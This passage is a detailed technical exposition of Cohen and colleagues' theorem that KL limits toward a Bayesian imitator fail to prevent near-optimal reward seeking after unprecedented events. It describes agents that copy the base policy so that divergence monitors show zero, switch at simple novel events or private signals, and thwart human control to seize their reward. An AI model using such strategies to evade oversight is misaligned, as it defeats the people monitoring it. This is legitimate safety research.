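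The search ends for any target below the maximum, however close. Nobody has to know in advance which targets are low enough, because the argument only requires that a program with a suitable target exists. The mixture contains a program for every target, and those with impossible targets never produce an action.

Because the number of steps is finite here, a program containing the giant table earns exactly the maximum. Accepting slightly less reward allows a program shorter than the table. Leike and Hutter point out that when an agent's rewards continue indefinitely, no computable policy attains the maximum under the mixture. They prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close by storing the best actions for the first k steps in a table and ignoring the heavily discounted rewards after that. The proof does not show that these policies have short programs.

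### The length in bits

The search program's length is at most

K(U) + K(v · ξ(history)) + d,

where d is the length of the code for the search itself. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, enough for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. It does not depend on the reward or on the number of steps. The full theorem adds the length of a test that recognises a novel situation.

If the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, U can be the average of the observed rewards, which takes a few instructions to compute. U also has to specify the number of steps, m. A round number such as a billion has a very short description, while an arbitrary number of that size takes about 40 bits: 30 for its binary digits and about 10 to mark where they end.

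The term K(v · ξ(history)) is harder to estimate, because ξ(history) is an extremely small number with no obvious pattern. If it is about 2^−1,000,000,000, the program can store the target as 10 significant binary digits and an exponent. Rounding the target down to 10 digits loses less than 0.2 percent of its value. (If the highest value has exactly 10 digits, subtracting 1 in the last place also loses less than 0.2 percent.) The exponent, an arbitrary number near a billion, takes about 40 bits, so the whole term is about 50 bits.

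A cruder target saves little. Using three significant digits instead of ten would save 7 bits and lose up to a quarter of the value, but the exponent would still need 40 bits, because each unit of error in it changes the target by a factor of two. The exponent also grows with the record, so strictly this term increases with more training data, although Cohen and colleagues say that more data affects their bound only by making novel events harder to describe. The increase is slow, since going from an exponent of a billion to one of a trillion adds about ten bits.

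The stored target alone takes 50 bits, or about 35 nats, which puts the guarantee above a KL limit of 20 nats. No one has measured d, but if the search code takes 1,000 bits, and U and the target take 50 each, the total is 1,100 bits, or 762 nats. Over a reply of 1,000 tokens that is 0.76 nats per token, a large departure from the base policy, but over a billion actions it is less than a millionth of a nat per action. A lifetime limit large enough for the half-and-half refund policy to handle 500 complaints, at 1.614 nats each, would exceed 762 nats. The bound is therefore informative about long-lived agents with large total limits, but it proves almost nothing about a short conversation with a limit of 10 or 20 nats.

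### Rewards with long descriptions

Every deterministic policy maximises some reward, so maximising reward does not by itself make a policy simple. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this fact in a different argument, about whether one can work out what people want by finding the simplest explanation of their behaviour. An explanation here consists of a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. For any policy, they define a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for all others. A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, then reproduces the policy.

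This is almost the shortest possible explanation of the behaviour, and it gives no information about what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann say that in most languages the planner needs only a loop, a comparison and perhaps some storage. But the reward function contains the whole policy, so the planner and reward together are about as long as the policy. A short planner gives a short policy only if the reward is also short, so premise 3 depends on K(U).

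Their result also doesn't establish everything that premise 3 requires of the planner. They show that a planner that considers only the immediate reward is short. They include a "fully rational" planner in an appendix on manipulating people, but don't estimate its length there. Cohen and colleagues' program must look ahead to step m in an environment that it must also learn to predict, and they supply the code for this in their proof.

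A realistic reward function, such as a reward model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, can take up to 1.1 × 10^11 bits to write down. If U has to include all of the weights, the guarantee becomes 78 billion nats, which is useless. The weights may compress, but nobody expects them to compress to a few hundred bits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a proof, that any account of human preferences that people would endorse is also long, partly because it must specify the size of every bias in human decisions. If they are right, the theorem's guarantee is much tighter for a crude reward than for one that captures what people want.

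A long reward function can still have a short near-maximiser. For example, a satisfaction model with billions of weights might give almost its top score to a policy that always pays a refund, which takes only a few bits to specify. But Premise 3 does not guarantee that such a short policy exists, so one would have to check for each reward function.

Cohen and colleagues' setting avoids the problem in another way. If the agent sees its reward as part of each observation, U only has to add up the rewards. The reward model is then part of the environment, and ξ has to learn to predict it along with everything else. The policy's program no longer has to include the 10^11 bits, because the code for ξ is part of d and has the same length whatever ξ has learned.

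Under this solution, the policy maximises the reward that ξ predicts, which may differ greatly from the real reward if the record contains few rewards. The solution also does not fit the usual training of language models, in which the training algorithm receives the score but the text that the model reads does not include it. And a utility function that only adds up incoming numbers assigns maximum utility to an agent that takes control of those numbers. The short description is therefore most plausible in the case that Cohen and colleagues worry about most, an agent that acts in the world and can interfere with its own reward.

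### Search as compression

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) makes a similar argument about trained networks. It describes a learned program that searches for good actions as a compressed version of the policy it carries out. Its main example is a program that has to find a path through a single long maze. Listing 1,000 left-or-right turns takes about 1,000 bits, but a general maze-solving program is the same length whatever the maze. A training process that favours short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

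The same work gives a rough model of when searching pays. Training can supply P bits of optimisation in total, which it must divide among N situations that each need a different policy. If the trained program does x bits of search for itself in each situation, and acquiring that ability uses f(x) bits of the training, then each situation receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Suppose f(x) = 10x. Each extra bit of search then adds 1 bit in every situation and costs 10/N, so searching is worthwhile once there are more than ten situations. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it gives counterexamples to the general idea. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for instance, so a program gains nothing there by searching.

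This argument has to show more than premise 3 does, because it concerns which programs training will find. Training that proceeds by small improvements may never reach a search algorithm if a partly built one is useless. Cohen and colleagues don't have to show that training would find the program, because their Bayes mixture contains every program from the start. Applying their conclusion to a real network does require showing this, because the network contains only what training has put there.

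### The running time of the search

No computer could run the search program. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000^256, or about 2^3831, possible replies of 256 tokens, and the program would also have to evaluate every computable hypothesis about the environment. Its running time doesn't affect its weight under the simplicity prior, which penalises only length.

Other priors do penalise running time. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues suggest listing only programs whose running time grows in proportion to input length, partly because this makes their imitator computable. Such a list would exclude an exhaustive search, so the current proof of premise 3 would fail.

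In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a gentler penalty called a speed prior. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) defines a variant that gives a program of L bits the weight 2^−L/t if it takes t steps to produce the data. Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program. In Schmidhuber's version, the weight is 2^−2L/t up to a constant factor, so program length counts twice as much.

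Under the variant, trying all 2^3831 replies adds at least 3,831 bits for running time. Writing the best reply directly into the program adds 3,831 bits of length, so exhaustive search saves nothing for a single decision. It does save bits if the same search is used in many situations. With 1,000 different prompts, the search takes 1,000 times as long, which adds 10 more bits, while storing 1,000 replies takes 3.8 million bits. Even so, the search's total of 3,841 bits is 2,660 nats, far more than the search adds under the simplicity prior.

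Shorter searches can add little to the penalty, because it depends on the total time needed to produce the whole history. If a program has imitated the demonstrator for 10^15 steps, searching for another 10^15 steps adds one bit, and a search of 10^18 steps would add about 10 bits. This helps a program that imitates the demonstrator throughout the record and starts searching only in a new situation, as long as a search of that size is enough to find a good policy.

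Filan and colleagues provide evidence that a careful predictor need not give slow programs much weight. They prove that, if an efficient program can estimate the source's probabilities, a predictor using their speed prior makes few more errors than one that uses the source's true probabilities. The divergence term in their error bound grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. A predictor can therefore imitate an efficient demonstrator well while giving very slow searches almost no weight. Their predictor is also impractical, because it cannot run in polynomial time, but its accuracy does not depend on slow hypotheses.

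Under any of these priors, premise 3 needs a planner that is both short and fast. The successful programs for chess and Go suggest that this is hard. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes them as combining a tree search written by people with learned rules of thumb about which moves to examine. The tree search is short, but the learned part, which makes it fast enough to be useful, is a network with millions of weights. The paper also predicts that a penalty on running time will work against programs that search, because it favours working out good rules in advance, during training.

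Armstrong and Mindermann found that penalising time did not change their result. But they can assume that the person's policy is fast, and their uninformative explanations just run that policy. A near-optimal policy is not available to copy, so the program has to find it.

### The choice of programming language

No theorem limits how large d may be in an awkward programming language. Changing the language adds only a constant to a predictor's total error, but Leike and Hutter show that it can harm a reward-maximising agent much more, because the language also determines which policies count as near-optimal.

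Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy π and small number ε, this prior is a mixture that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. While the agent follows π, this environment makes exactly the same predictions as the normal mixture, so no observation is evidence against it. The best action is then always the one π takes, provided that π's expected reward stays above ε. An agent with such a prior could go on predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, although random guessing would get half of them right.

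With ε = 0.01, every program in the original language becomes at most 7 bits longer in the language needed for a dogmatic prior. Translating in the other direction requires a much longer program, because the translator has to contain π. A dogmatic prior could even be reassuring for the argument about KL limits, because if π were the demonstrator's policy, a policy would have to act like the demonstrator to be near-optimal. But the designers would need a program for the demonstrator to build that prior, and if they had one they would not need an imitator.

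Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but they have no accepted test for a natural one. They describe how Markus Müller looked for a stable way to weight languages by how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. Requiring short translators to and from a reference language only moves the problem to choosing the reference language.

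## The proof that such a policy is close to the predictive model in a novel situation

The search program on its own would predict the demonstrator's record as badly as the half-and-half refund policy did. The proof therefore combines it with other programs that predict the demonstrator well, so that the search starts only when something happens for the first time.

An event E is a set of histories, and it happens when the history so far belongs to that set. The event is unprecedented if no earlier stage of the history belonged to the set. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the set of histories after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. For the program that handles complaints, a simpler event is the arrival of a message with no text. The formalism comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which used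 it for a different purpose. That paper describes an agent that plans for the worst case over a set of world-models and shows that, given an assumption about those models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause unprecedented events.

K(E) is the length of the shortest program that outputs yes for every history in E and no for all others. A few instructions are enough to test for an empty message. The White House test is probably much longer, because it has to predict what an action will do. An event is unprecedented when its test outputs yes for the first time, even if the event is neither strange nor difficult to handle.

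### The theorem

Let h be the history at time t, let m be the last step of the agent's life, and let V* be the highest value attainable from h according to ξ. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues is as follows. There is a constant d such that, for every utility function U and every event E, if E happens for the first time at time t, then for every target v below V* there is a policy π whose value exceeds v and for which

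KL(π‖ξ) < ( d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) ) / log 2.

Since d comes first in the statement, the same number has to work for every reward, event, starting time and length of life, and it depends only on the programming language. The policy comes last, so it may depend on everything before it, including the history and the target. The demonstrator does not appear in the statement, so the bound holds even if the recorded actions come from the most careful people available.

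The KL divergence in the theorem covers all the agent's remaining actions together:

KL(π‖ξ) = max over o of Σ π(a | h, o) · log( π(a | h, o) / ξ(a | h, o) ).

Here a is a sequence of actions from time t to m, the sum runs over all such sequences, and o is a sequence of observations over the same period. Each action can depend only on earlier observations. The maximum selects the observations that make the two policies easiest to tell apart.

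Suppose a policy copies the base policy unless a certain message arrives, which happens in one lifetime out of a thousand. When the message arrives, the policy takes an action that the base policy would take one time in a million. Its divergence averaged over the environment's behaviour is 0.014 nats, but its worst-case divergence is 13.8 nats. The theorem bounds the worst case and therefore also the average, which can never be larger.

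### Copying first and switching later

For every program s in the mixture, the proof constructs a twin program s′. The twin receives the whole history and checks whether E has happened. If not, it runs s. If so, it finds the point where E first happened and runs the search program from there. The test for E determines both when the twin switches and where the search begins, so the twin does not have to store a date.

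The twin contains the text of s, the test for E, the utility function, the target for the search and some fixed code. Its extra length is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d bits.

The mixture contains twins for every possible target, but the proof uses only the twins with the correct target. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, and a twin has at most Δ more bits than its original, so every twin has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of its original.

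Until E happens, a twin and its original give every action the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor at each step, so their ratio stays constant. Even a billion actions before E would provide no evidence favouring one over the other.

In the refund example, the half-and-half policy had a 20-bit program, but after 1,000 complaints with 10 refunds, the ceiling on its divergence from the mixture was at least 630 nats. Suppose instead that each twin copies its original until the first empty message and then refunds half the time. If the test and the switch add another 20 bits, Δ is 40, and the ceiling at the moment of switching is 27.7 nats.

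The last step is to add up the twins. Two different programs never share a twin, because each twin contains the text of its original. The posterior weights of all the originals sum to one, so the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the posterior weight. They may have behaved very differently before E, but afterwards they all follow the same near-optimal policy. Hence, for any later actions a and observations o,

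ξ(a | h, o) ≥ 2^−Δ · π(a | h, o).

This step applies the mixture inequality again, with a group of hypotheses in place of a single one. If the proof used the twin of only one program, the upper bound would include an extra term for that program's posterior weight. Because the proof uses the whole group, the bound doesn't depend on which model of the demonstrator predicts best or how long its program is.

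### The bound in bits and nats

Taking logarithms of the last inequality bounds the divergence by Δ bits, or 0.693Δ nats. As before, this bound holds in the worst case over observations.

In the 2024 text, the theorem's printed bound is true but looser than the proof supports. Cohen and colleagues divide Δ by log 2, which with natural logarithms gives 1.44 × Δ nats, about 2.08 times the figure from the proof. With base-2 logarithms, log 2 is 1, so the theorem and the proof both give Δ bits.

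For example, if the utility function takes 50 bits, the target 50, the event 30 and the fixed code 200, then Δ is 330 bits and the ceiling is 229 nats. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00023 nats per action. The printed formula would give a ceiling of 476 nats.

Two hundred bits is probably too low for d, since it is only 25 characters of ordinary text. With the 1,000 bits assumed earlier for the search code, Δ becomes 1,130 bits and the ceiling becomes 783 nats, or 0.00078 nats per action over the same million actions.

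A share of 2^−330 is about 5 in 10^100. The proof therefore does not imply that a Bayesian imitator predicts the demonstrator will turn into a reward maximiser at the first empty message. Someone sampling actions from the imitator might never see this happen. The "real probability" in Premise 1 can be extremely small in this proof. It matters only because KL divergence depends on its logarithm, and because a policy trained on reward does not depend on the imitator happening to sample this behaviour.

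### The agent's own actions as evidence about the demonstrator

The ceiling is a total for the agent's remaining life because the mixture keeps updating after the agent takes over. In the formal definition, the posterior weights for predicting actions depend on every past action, including the agent's own. The hypotheses take observations as inputs, but the mixture does not count observations as evidence about how the demonstrator acts.

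Suppose that after the first empty message the originals refund 1 percent of the time, and the twins, which hold 1/1024 of the weight, always refund. An agent that always refunds then diverges from the mixture as follows.

| Refund after the empty message | Probability under the mixture | Nats added |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.011 | 4.51 |
| Second | 0.098 | 2.32 |
| Third | 0.908 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.999 | 0.001 |

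The total never exceeds ln 1024, or 6.93 nats, however many refunds follow. After three refunds, the twins hold 99.9 percent of the weight, and the mixture predicts refunds almost as confidently as the agent makes them. But the mixture has updated on those three decisions as if the demonstrator had made them, when the

agent made them alone.

Freezing the posterior weights at the end of the demonstrator's record would instead leave the twins with their share of 1/1024. Each refund would then add 4.51 nats, and a hundred would add 451. The proof would limit only the divergence of each action separately, and with Δ at 330 bits that limit would be 229 nats per action, which is too loose to be useful. The lifetime guarantee therefore depends on the mixture continuing to learn from actions that are not the demonstrator's.

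Freezing the mixture's weights would not prevent harm from a single decisive action, because the agent only has to depart from the base policy once. It would also require a predictor that can distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the agent's. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it writes, but its predictions depend on the text so far, and plain text doesn't show who wrote it. In this respect, an ordinary base model is more like the updating mixture than the frozen one.

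### KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats

In their experiment with a language model, Cohen and colleagues used budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole episode. These are about 14 and 29 bits, less than four characters of text. The stored target alone is larger than either budget, so the theorem cannot guarantee that a near-optimal policy fits within either one.

It also doesn't follow that the budgets are safe, because the theorem gives only an upper bound and the true divergence may be much lower. The proof counts only the twins and leaves out the rest of the mixture, including shorter programs that behave similarly and the probability that the originals give to the same actions. For example, if the originals refund 1 percent of complaints, an agent that always refunds adds at most 4.61 nats per complaint even without any twins. Over 40 complaints this comes to 184 nats, which is below the theorem's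 bound of 229. The twins improve the bound only from about the fiftieth refund onwards.

A small budget can also permit the near-optimal policy some of the time. Suppose that when E happens the agent follows the near-optimal policy with probability q and otherwise follows the base policy. Because KL divergence is convex, the combined policy's divergence is at most q times that of the near-optimal policy. With a ceiling of 229 nats, a budget of 10 nats therefore allows a q of 4.4 percent, and a budget of 20 nats allows 8.7 percent. With a ceiling of 783 nats, the figures are 1.3 and 2.6 percent.

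Such an agent's average reward would still be far from the maximum, so this does not contradict the earlier point about the theorem. But if a single episode of near-maximal reward would be a disaster, a 4.4 percent chance of one is worrying. Reward training might not lead to this gamble, though. If the base policy earns 0.5 and the maximum is 1, a 4.4 percent chance of the maximum adds only 0.022 to the average, and the agent could probably gain more by using the same 10 nats for small improvements everywhere.

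A limit on the KL divergence per action can allow a much larger total. At 0.001 nats per action, a million actions allow 1,000 nats, more than either 229 or 783. To exclude every near-optimal policy after the event, the total has to stay below the ceiling no matter how long the agent runs.

### What the mixture has to contain

The construction requires the mixture to include a twin for each program, and a shorter list of hypotheses may not include any. Suppose the list contains only the strict and generous demonstrators from the first refund example, who refund 1 and 50 percent of complaints. After the record of 1,000 complaints with 10 refunds, almost all the weight is on the strict demonstrator. If an agent then begins to refund everything, each refund adds about 4.6 nats to the KL divergence for roughly the first 160 complaints. After that, most of the weight is on the generous demonstrator,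 and each further refund adds 0.69 nats. The total grows without limit because neither demonstrator always refunds.

The list does not have to be complete, because the argument still works if only some of the hypotheses that predict the demonstrator well have versions that switch to the near-optimal policy. If half of the originals, by posterior weight, had no twins, the remaining twins would still hold half of the share that the proof requires, and the ceiling would rise by one bit, or 0.69 nats. If only one original in a thousand had a twin, again by weight, the ceiling would rise by just 6.9 nats.

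### From existence to training

Theorem 1 proves that a near-optimal policy exists within a certain distance of the mixture. It does not show that any training method would find one. Cohen and colleagues show this only for an idealised optimiser, after replacing ξ with a computable estimate. The optimiser goes through all policies in parallel and calculates upper bounds on their divergence from that estimate. Once a policy's bound falls below the limit, the optimiser permanently adds the policy to a list of permitted policies. It then acts on the permitted policy with the highest value found so far.

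With enough computing time, this optimiser comes arbitrarily close to the best value the limit allows. As the estimate of ξ improves, a limit above the theorem's ceiling no longer prevents the optimiser from achieving near-maximal value after E. Its policy may differ from the one in the proof, but if near-maximal value is itself the danger, the difference doesn't matter.

Ordinary reward training learns from actions that the current policy has tried. If the base model would produce a behaviour once in 10^100 attempts, training will not sample it directly and could reach it only through intermediate policies that also raise the reward. The proof does not show that such a path exists. In the 2025 version, Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

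In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the problem to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which an attacker maximises almost any chosen function while changing an image only slightly. In this analogy, the flawed reward corresponds to the chosen function and the base model to the original image. The comparison makes it more plausible that an optimiser would find policies that are unusual yet close to the base model, but it does not show that those policies would be near-optimal.

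### Why near-maximal reward might be dangerous

The proof does not involve harm, so to draw a conclusion about safety, Cohen and colleagues assume a setting in which any policy whose value is sufficiently close to the maximum is unacceptably risky. They cite three earlier works in support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied a world of limited resources in which the measured objective leaves out some things people care about. Maximising that objective can, in plausible settings, be arbitrarily bad for people overall. For example, a complaints program rewarded for customer satisfaction has no incentive to preserve the company's money.

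Turner and colleagues (2021) define power as the ability to achieve a randomly drawn goal and find that optimal policies tend to seek it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent can make maximal long-term reward nearly certain only if it has extensive control over whatever might physically interfere with it, including people. Among other things, they assume that the available actions make such control possible.

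These reasons for concern apply to some agents, but not under every reward. Cohen and colleagues worry most about an agent that can thwart human control and set its own reward to the maximum for all later steps. In this case, no safe strategy earns nearly as much permanently, and the agent is clever enough to recognise the unsafe ones. They call this setting fairly plausible. If a safe strategy could earn almost as much as an unsafe one, a near-optimal policy might be harmless.

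The gap between the best safe policy and the maximum is therefore crucial. In the earlier complaints example, a reply earned 0.5, a refund 0.9 and editing the customer's rating 1.0. If the agent's utility is its average reward, a policy that only refunds can meet a target of 0.85, but no policy can meet a target of 0.95 without editing ratings. The theorem covers both targets, and its ceiling is almost the same for each because the stored number takes about 50 bits in either case. Closeness to the mixture therefore provides hardly any extra protection against the higher target. The theorem does not cover a policy that does serious harm while earning a moderate reward.

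In another LessWrong exchange, about rewards that people would be glad to see maximised, one reader suggested that a system that can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Another replied that reward can generalise further than behaviour, since people might reasonably reward a program for winning at chess or curing malaria even if it took some steps they would never take themselves. On this view, people often train on reward in order to get behaviour unlike the demonstrator's, and how dangerous that behaviour is depends on what the reward leaves out.

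How much this closeness matters also depends on what the agent expects from unfamiliar strategies. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) address the same concern, that reinforcement learners can earn high reward in novel and unintended ways, by changing the agent's beliefs about reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent becomes averse to novel schemes because it has much to lose and little to gain. If L is 1,000, a scheme with a 0.2 percent chance of the negative reward has an expected loss of 2, twice the highest true reward possible in a single step. A policy that is near-optimal by such an agent's own expectations would avoid the scheme, so the policy's closeness to the predictive model would be much less of a concern.

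## Waiting for a novel event, and the effect of more demonstrations

Theorem 1 bounds the KL divergence that an agent adds after a novel event happens, but a lifetime KL limit applies from the moment the agent takes over from the demonstrator, which may be much earlier. The agent can copy the base policy exactly until the event happens. Copying adds no divergence, so the agent reaches the event with its whole KL budget left. Cohen and colleagues call this a valid strategy as long as the task does not require urgent action.

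### Adding up KL divergence over time

Fix the observations, and let a be the actions before some step and b the actions from that step on. Each policy's probability for the whole sequence is a product, such as π(a, b) = π(a) · π(b | a), so the log-ratio of the two policies is a sum:

log( π(a, b)/β(a, b) ) = log( π(a)/β(a) ) + log( π(b | a)/β(b | a) ).

Averaging over the actions that π takes gives

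KL(whole) = KL(early) + Σ π(a) · KL(later, given a).

If π copies β until the event first happens, then π(a) equals β(a) for every action a in the early steps, so each early log-ratio is log 1, which is 0, and KL(early) is zero. The split between early and late steps can come at a different point in each history, because it depends on when the event first happens.

The lifetime limit takes the worst case over observations. The worst-case total can be smaller than the sum of the worst cases for the early and later parts, because different observations may maximise each part, but it can never be larger. Cohen and colleagues write the rule as an equality, which is exact only for fixed observations. The difference doesn't matter for an agent that waits, because the early part is zero whatever the agent observes.

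With Δ at 330 bits, the ceiling after the event was 229 nats. An agent with a lifetime budget of 250 nats can therefore follow the near-optimal policy if it has copied the base policy until then. If it instead refunds 2 percent of complaints before the event, while the base policy refunds 1 percent, it adds 0.0039 nats per complaint and uses up its spare 21 nats after about 5,400 complaints. A designer who monitored the waiting agent's KL divergence would see zero at every step until the event and get no warning of the switch.

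### Why more demonstrations barely change the bound

The number of actions that the demonstrator took before the agent took over, k, does not appear in the theorem. A larger k makes the imitator more accurate, but it does not make a larger KL budget safe, because a longer record shifts weight towards the programs that predict the demonstrator well and towards their twins in the same proportion. If the best program's share rises from 10 to 90 percent, its twin's share also grows ninefold.

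More data improve the imitator's predictions of the demonstrator. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) bounds the total future error after n observations by the information about the true source that those observations lack, plus K(n). In the paper's example, every observation is the same picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound for the whole sequence allows about a million errors, but after one picture the bound on future errors is a small constant. However, these bounds average over what the true source does, and until the novel event a twin predicts the demonstrator exactly as well as its original.

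More demonstrations can make a particular event no longer novel. If the record contains an empty message to which the demonstrator wrote a reply, the twins that always refund after the first empty message lose all their weight. The agent then needs another novel event, which is easy to find. After 1,000 demonstrated empty messages, the 1,024th is still unprecedented. Since 1,024 is 2^10, testing for it requires only the old test, a counter and the number 10, which takes about 7 bits to encode.

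The stored target in the bound also grows slightly with the record, as the discussion of the search program's length showed, so the bound is not quite independent of k. Still, Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers who want an imitator as the base policy for a goal-directed agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

### The simplest event still to come

Cohen and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that, in any environment, the description length of the simplest novel event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

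The proof uses the event "the time is T". This event happens exactly once, whatever anyone does, and a program can test for it by comparing the length of the history with T. K(E) is therefore K(T) plus a constant. An agent at step t can wait for any later T, so the simplest event still to come takes at most g(t) bits plus a constant to describe, where g(t) is the smallest K(T) over all T ≥ t.

The rest follows from a theorem that Zvonkin and Levin credit to Kolmogorov in their 1970 survey, *The Complexity of Finite Objects*. It states that g tends to infinity, but eventually stays below every computable function that does so. To see why, suppose that f is a computable, non-decreasing function with whole-number values that tends to infinity, and that f(t) ≤ g(t) at infinitely many steps t. For one such t, let a = f(t), and let T be the first step at which f exceeds a. T comes after t, so K(T)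 ≥ g(t) ≥ a.

But a short program can find T from a by computing f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on until the value exceeds a, so K(T) is at most K(a) plus a constant. If a is 1,000, any program that computes T must be at least 1,000 bits long, yet one of about 17 bits plus the constant computes it. Such a T exists for a as large as we like, and K(a) grows only about as fast as log a, so the two bounds contradict each other when a is large enough.

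Powers of two show how slow the growth is. Ebtekar and Cohen use a code that describes a whole number n in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant. The table omits constants, including the few bits for the instruction to raise two to a power.

| Steps so far | Next power of two | Steps to wait | Bits for that power of two | Bits for an arbitrary step of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
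| A million | 2^20 = 1,048,576 | 48,576 | 8.6 | 28.6 |
| A trillion | 2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776 | 99.5 billion | 10.2 | 50.6 |

Making the history a million times longer raises the description length of the next power of two by less than 2 bits, or about 1.1 nats. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with the simplest one from your second month of life. An adult has fewer simple new experiences left, but turning 10,000 days old, at age 27, is one.

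Proposition 2 describes even slower growth than the table, but an agent could not benefit from it in practice. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, a 2017 note, states that the largest number a program of at most n bits can print grows faster than any computable function of n. The simplest time still to come may therefore lie far beyond the end of the agent's life. Waiting for the next power of two is enough to keep K(E) small, and it at most doubles the length of the history.

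### How much an agent gains by waiting

Every step is a novel event because no earlier step had its number. The theorem therefore applies at every step, with the description length given in the table's last column. Waiting for step 2^20 instead of switching at an arbitrary step near a million saves about 20 bits, or 14 nats, and waiting saves about 28 nats near a trillion. Both savings are small compared with the ceilings of 229 or 783 nats, so simple novel events matter less to the theorem than premise 4 suggests. The theorem depends mostly on the twins' agreement with the demonstrator throughout the record.

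Hutter's results for pure prediction show the same effect. After n ones in a row, the ideal predictor gives a zero a probability of about 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, so it considers a zero more likely after 2^20 ones than after a random number of ones of similar size. For every sequence, it gives each possible next symbol other than the actual one a probability of at least about 2^−K(n). Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly the present moment. This measure covers both clock times and events such as an empty message.

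Waiting also loses reward. Theorem 1 measures a policy's value from the moment of the switch, so it excludes reward lost before then. Suppose an agent has 200,000 steps left after the first million, the base policy earns 0.5 per step, and the near-optimal policy earns 1. Waiting until step 2^20 reduces the average over those steps from 1 to 0.88, so an agent with 14 nats to spare would do better to switch at once.

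The agent could also cause a novel event itself. If the base policy would use a certain greeting once in 10,000 replies, using it deliberately adds 9.2 nats to the KL divergence, while waiting for it to come up by chance adds none. The urgency condition therefore limits the waiting strategy but does not protect against an agent whose KL budget is large enough for an early switch.

### Resets, memory and hidden signals

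The theorem assumes a single continuous history and a predictor that remembers all of it. If each conversation instead starts a new history, clock events are no longer novel. The demonstrator has already passed the 300th token in many conversations, and those records are evidence against any twin that switches there. Hutter notes a similar effect when the starting point of a sequence is unknown. One then has to average over its possible lengths, and the extra probability at simple numbers averages out.

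An ideal predictor of separate documents would still face simple novel events in their content. Suppose a short program computes a checksum for each document, and the checksum ends in 22 binary zeros for about one document in four million. After a million documents, there is a 79 percent chance that none has passed this test. If none has, the first to pass will be unprecedented, and describing the test takes only the checksum program and the number 22. An agent could copy the base policy through millions of documents and switch to a different policy in that one. A real network may not give any weight to such a switch, since it may be unable to compute the checksum.

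Resets also increase how much the new behaviour can add to the divergence. In the earlier example where the twins held 1/1024 of the weight, always refunding added at most 6.93 nats in total, because the mixture learned from the agent's own refunds. If each conversation erases that evidence, the agent can add up to 6.93 nats in each one, or 693 nats over a hundred conversations. Resets therefore restrain the agent under a fixed lifetime budget, but not if the budget starts afresh with each conversation.

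Gradually forgetting old steps has a weaker effect. A predictor that uses only the most recent steps cannot determine whether an empty message is the first one. But once the agent's refunds fill those steps, they still make more refunds likely.

The event also has to be visible to the predictor. If the agent responds to a private signal, no twin can test for it, and the switch appears to the predictor to come at an arbitrary step. A twin can still match the switch by storing the number of that step, which takes about 29 bits to describe after a million steps. Hiding the signal therefore loosens the guarantee only slightly.

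### Episodes in language models

Language models are much closer to the episodic case. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each episode ends at 256 tokens and has its own budget of 10 or 20 nats. The agent's input includes the fraction of the episode remaining, while the base model's input is only the text. A predictor that spread its weight evenly over a switch at each of the 256 positions would give each one 1/256, which is 5.5 nats. That is more than half of a 10-nat budget, but a small part of a lifetime budget of hundreds of nats.

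KL divergence is additive over any sequence, so an agent can still copy the base model for part of an episode and use its KL budget later. After the switch, the new behaviour can still come to add little further divergence, provided that the base model updates its predictions on the text so far. Proposition 2 does not apply here, because it describes what happens as a single history grows without end, and these histories stop at 256 tokens. Nothing guarantees that a simple novel event will occur within a particular episode either.

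A limit on the average divergence over episodes is looser, because a large divergence after a rare kind of prompt barely raises the average. The policy would still have to learn the right response to that prompt through reward training, either from similar prompts or by generalising from others.

Short episodes also make an ideal predictor more confident about what will not happen. Ebtekar and Cohen observe that, under Solomonoff's prior, confidence that something will never happen can grow more slowly than any computable function, but confidence about the near future typically becomes high much earlier. At an arbitrary step near a billion, where specifying a step number takes about 40 bits, the hypotheses that switch to new behaviour within the next 1,000 steps have a combined weight of about one in a billion, ignoring constants and the bits needed to describe that behaviour. This is reassuring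 for ordinary forecasting but helps a KL limit less, since making a one-in-a-billion event certain takes only 20.7 nats.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

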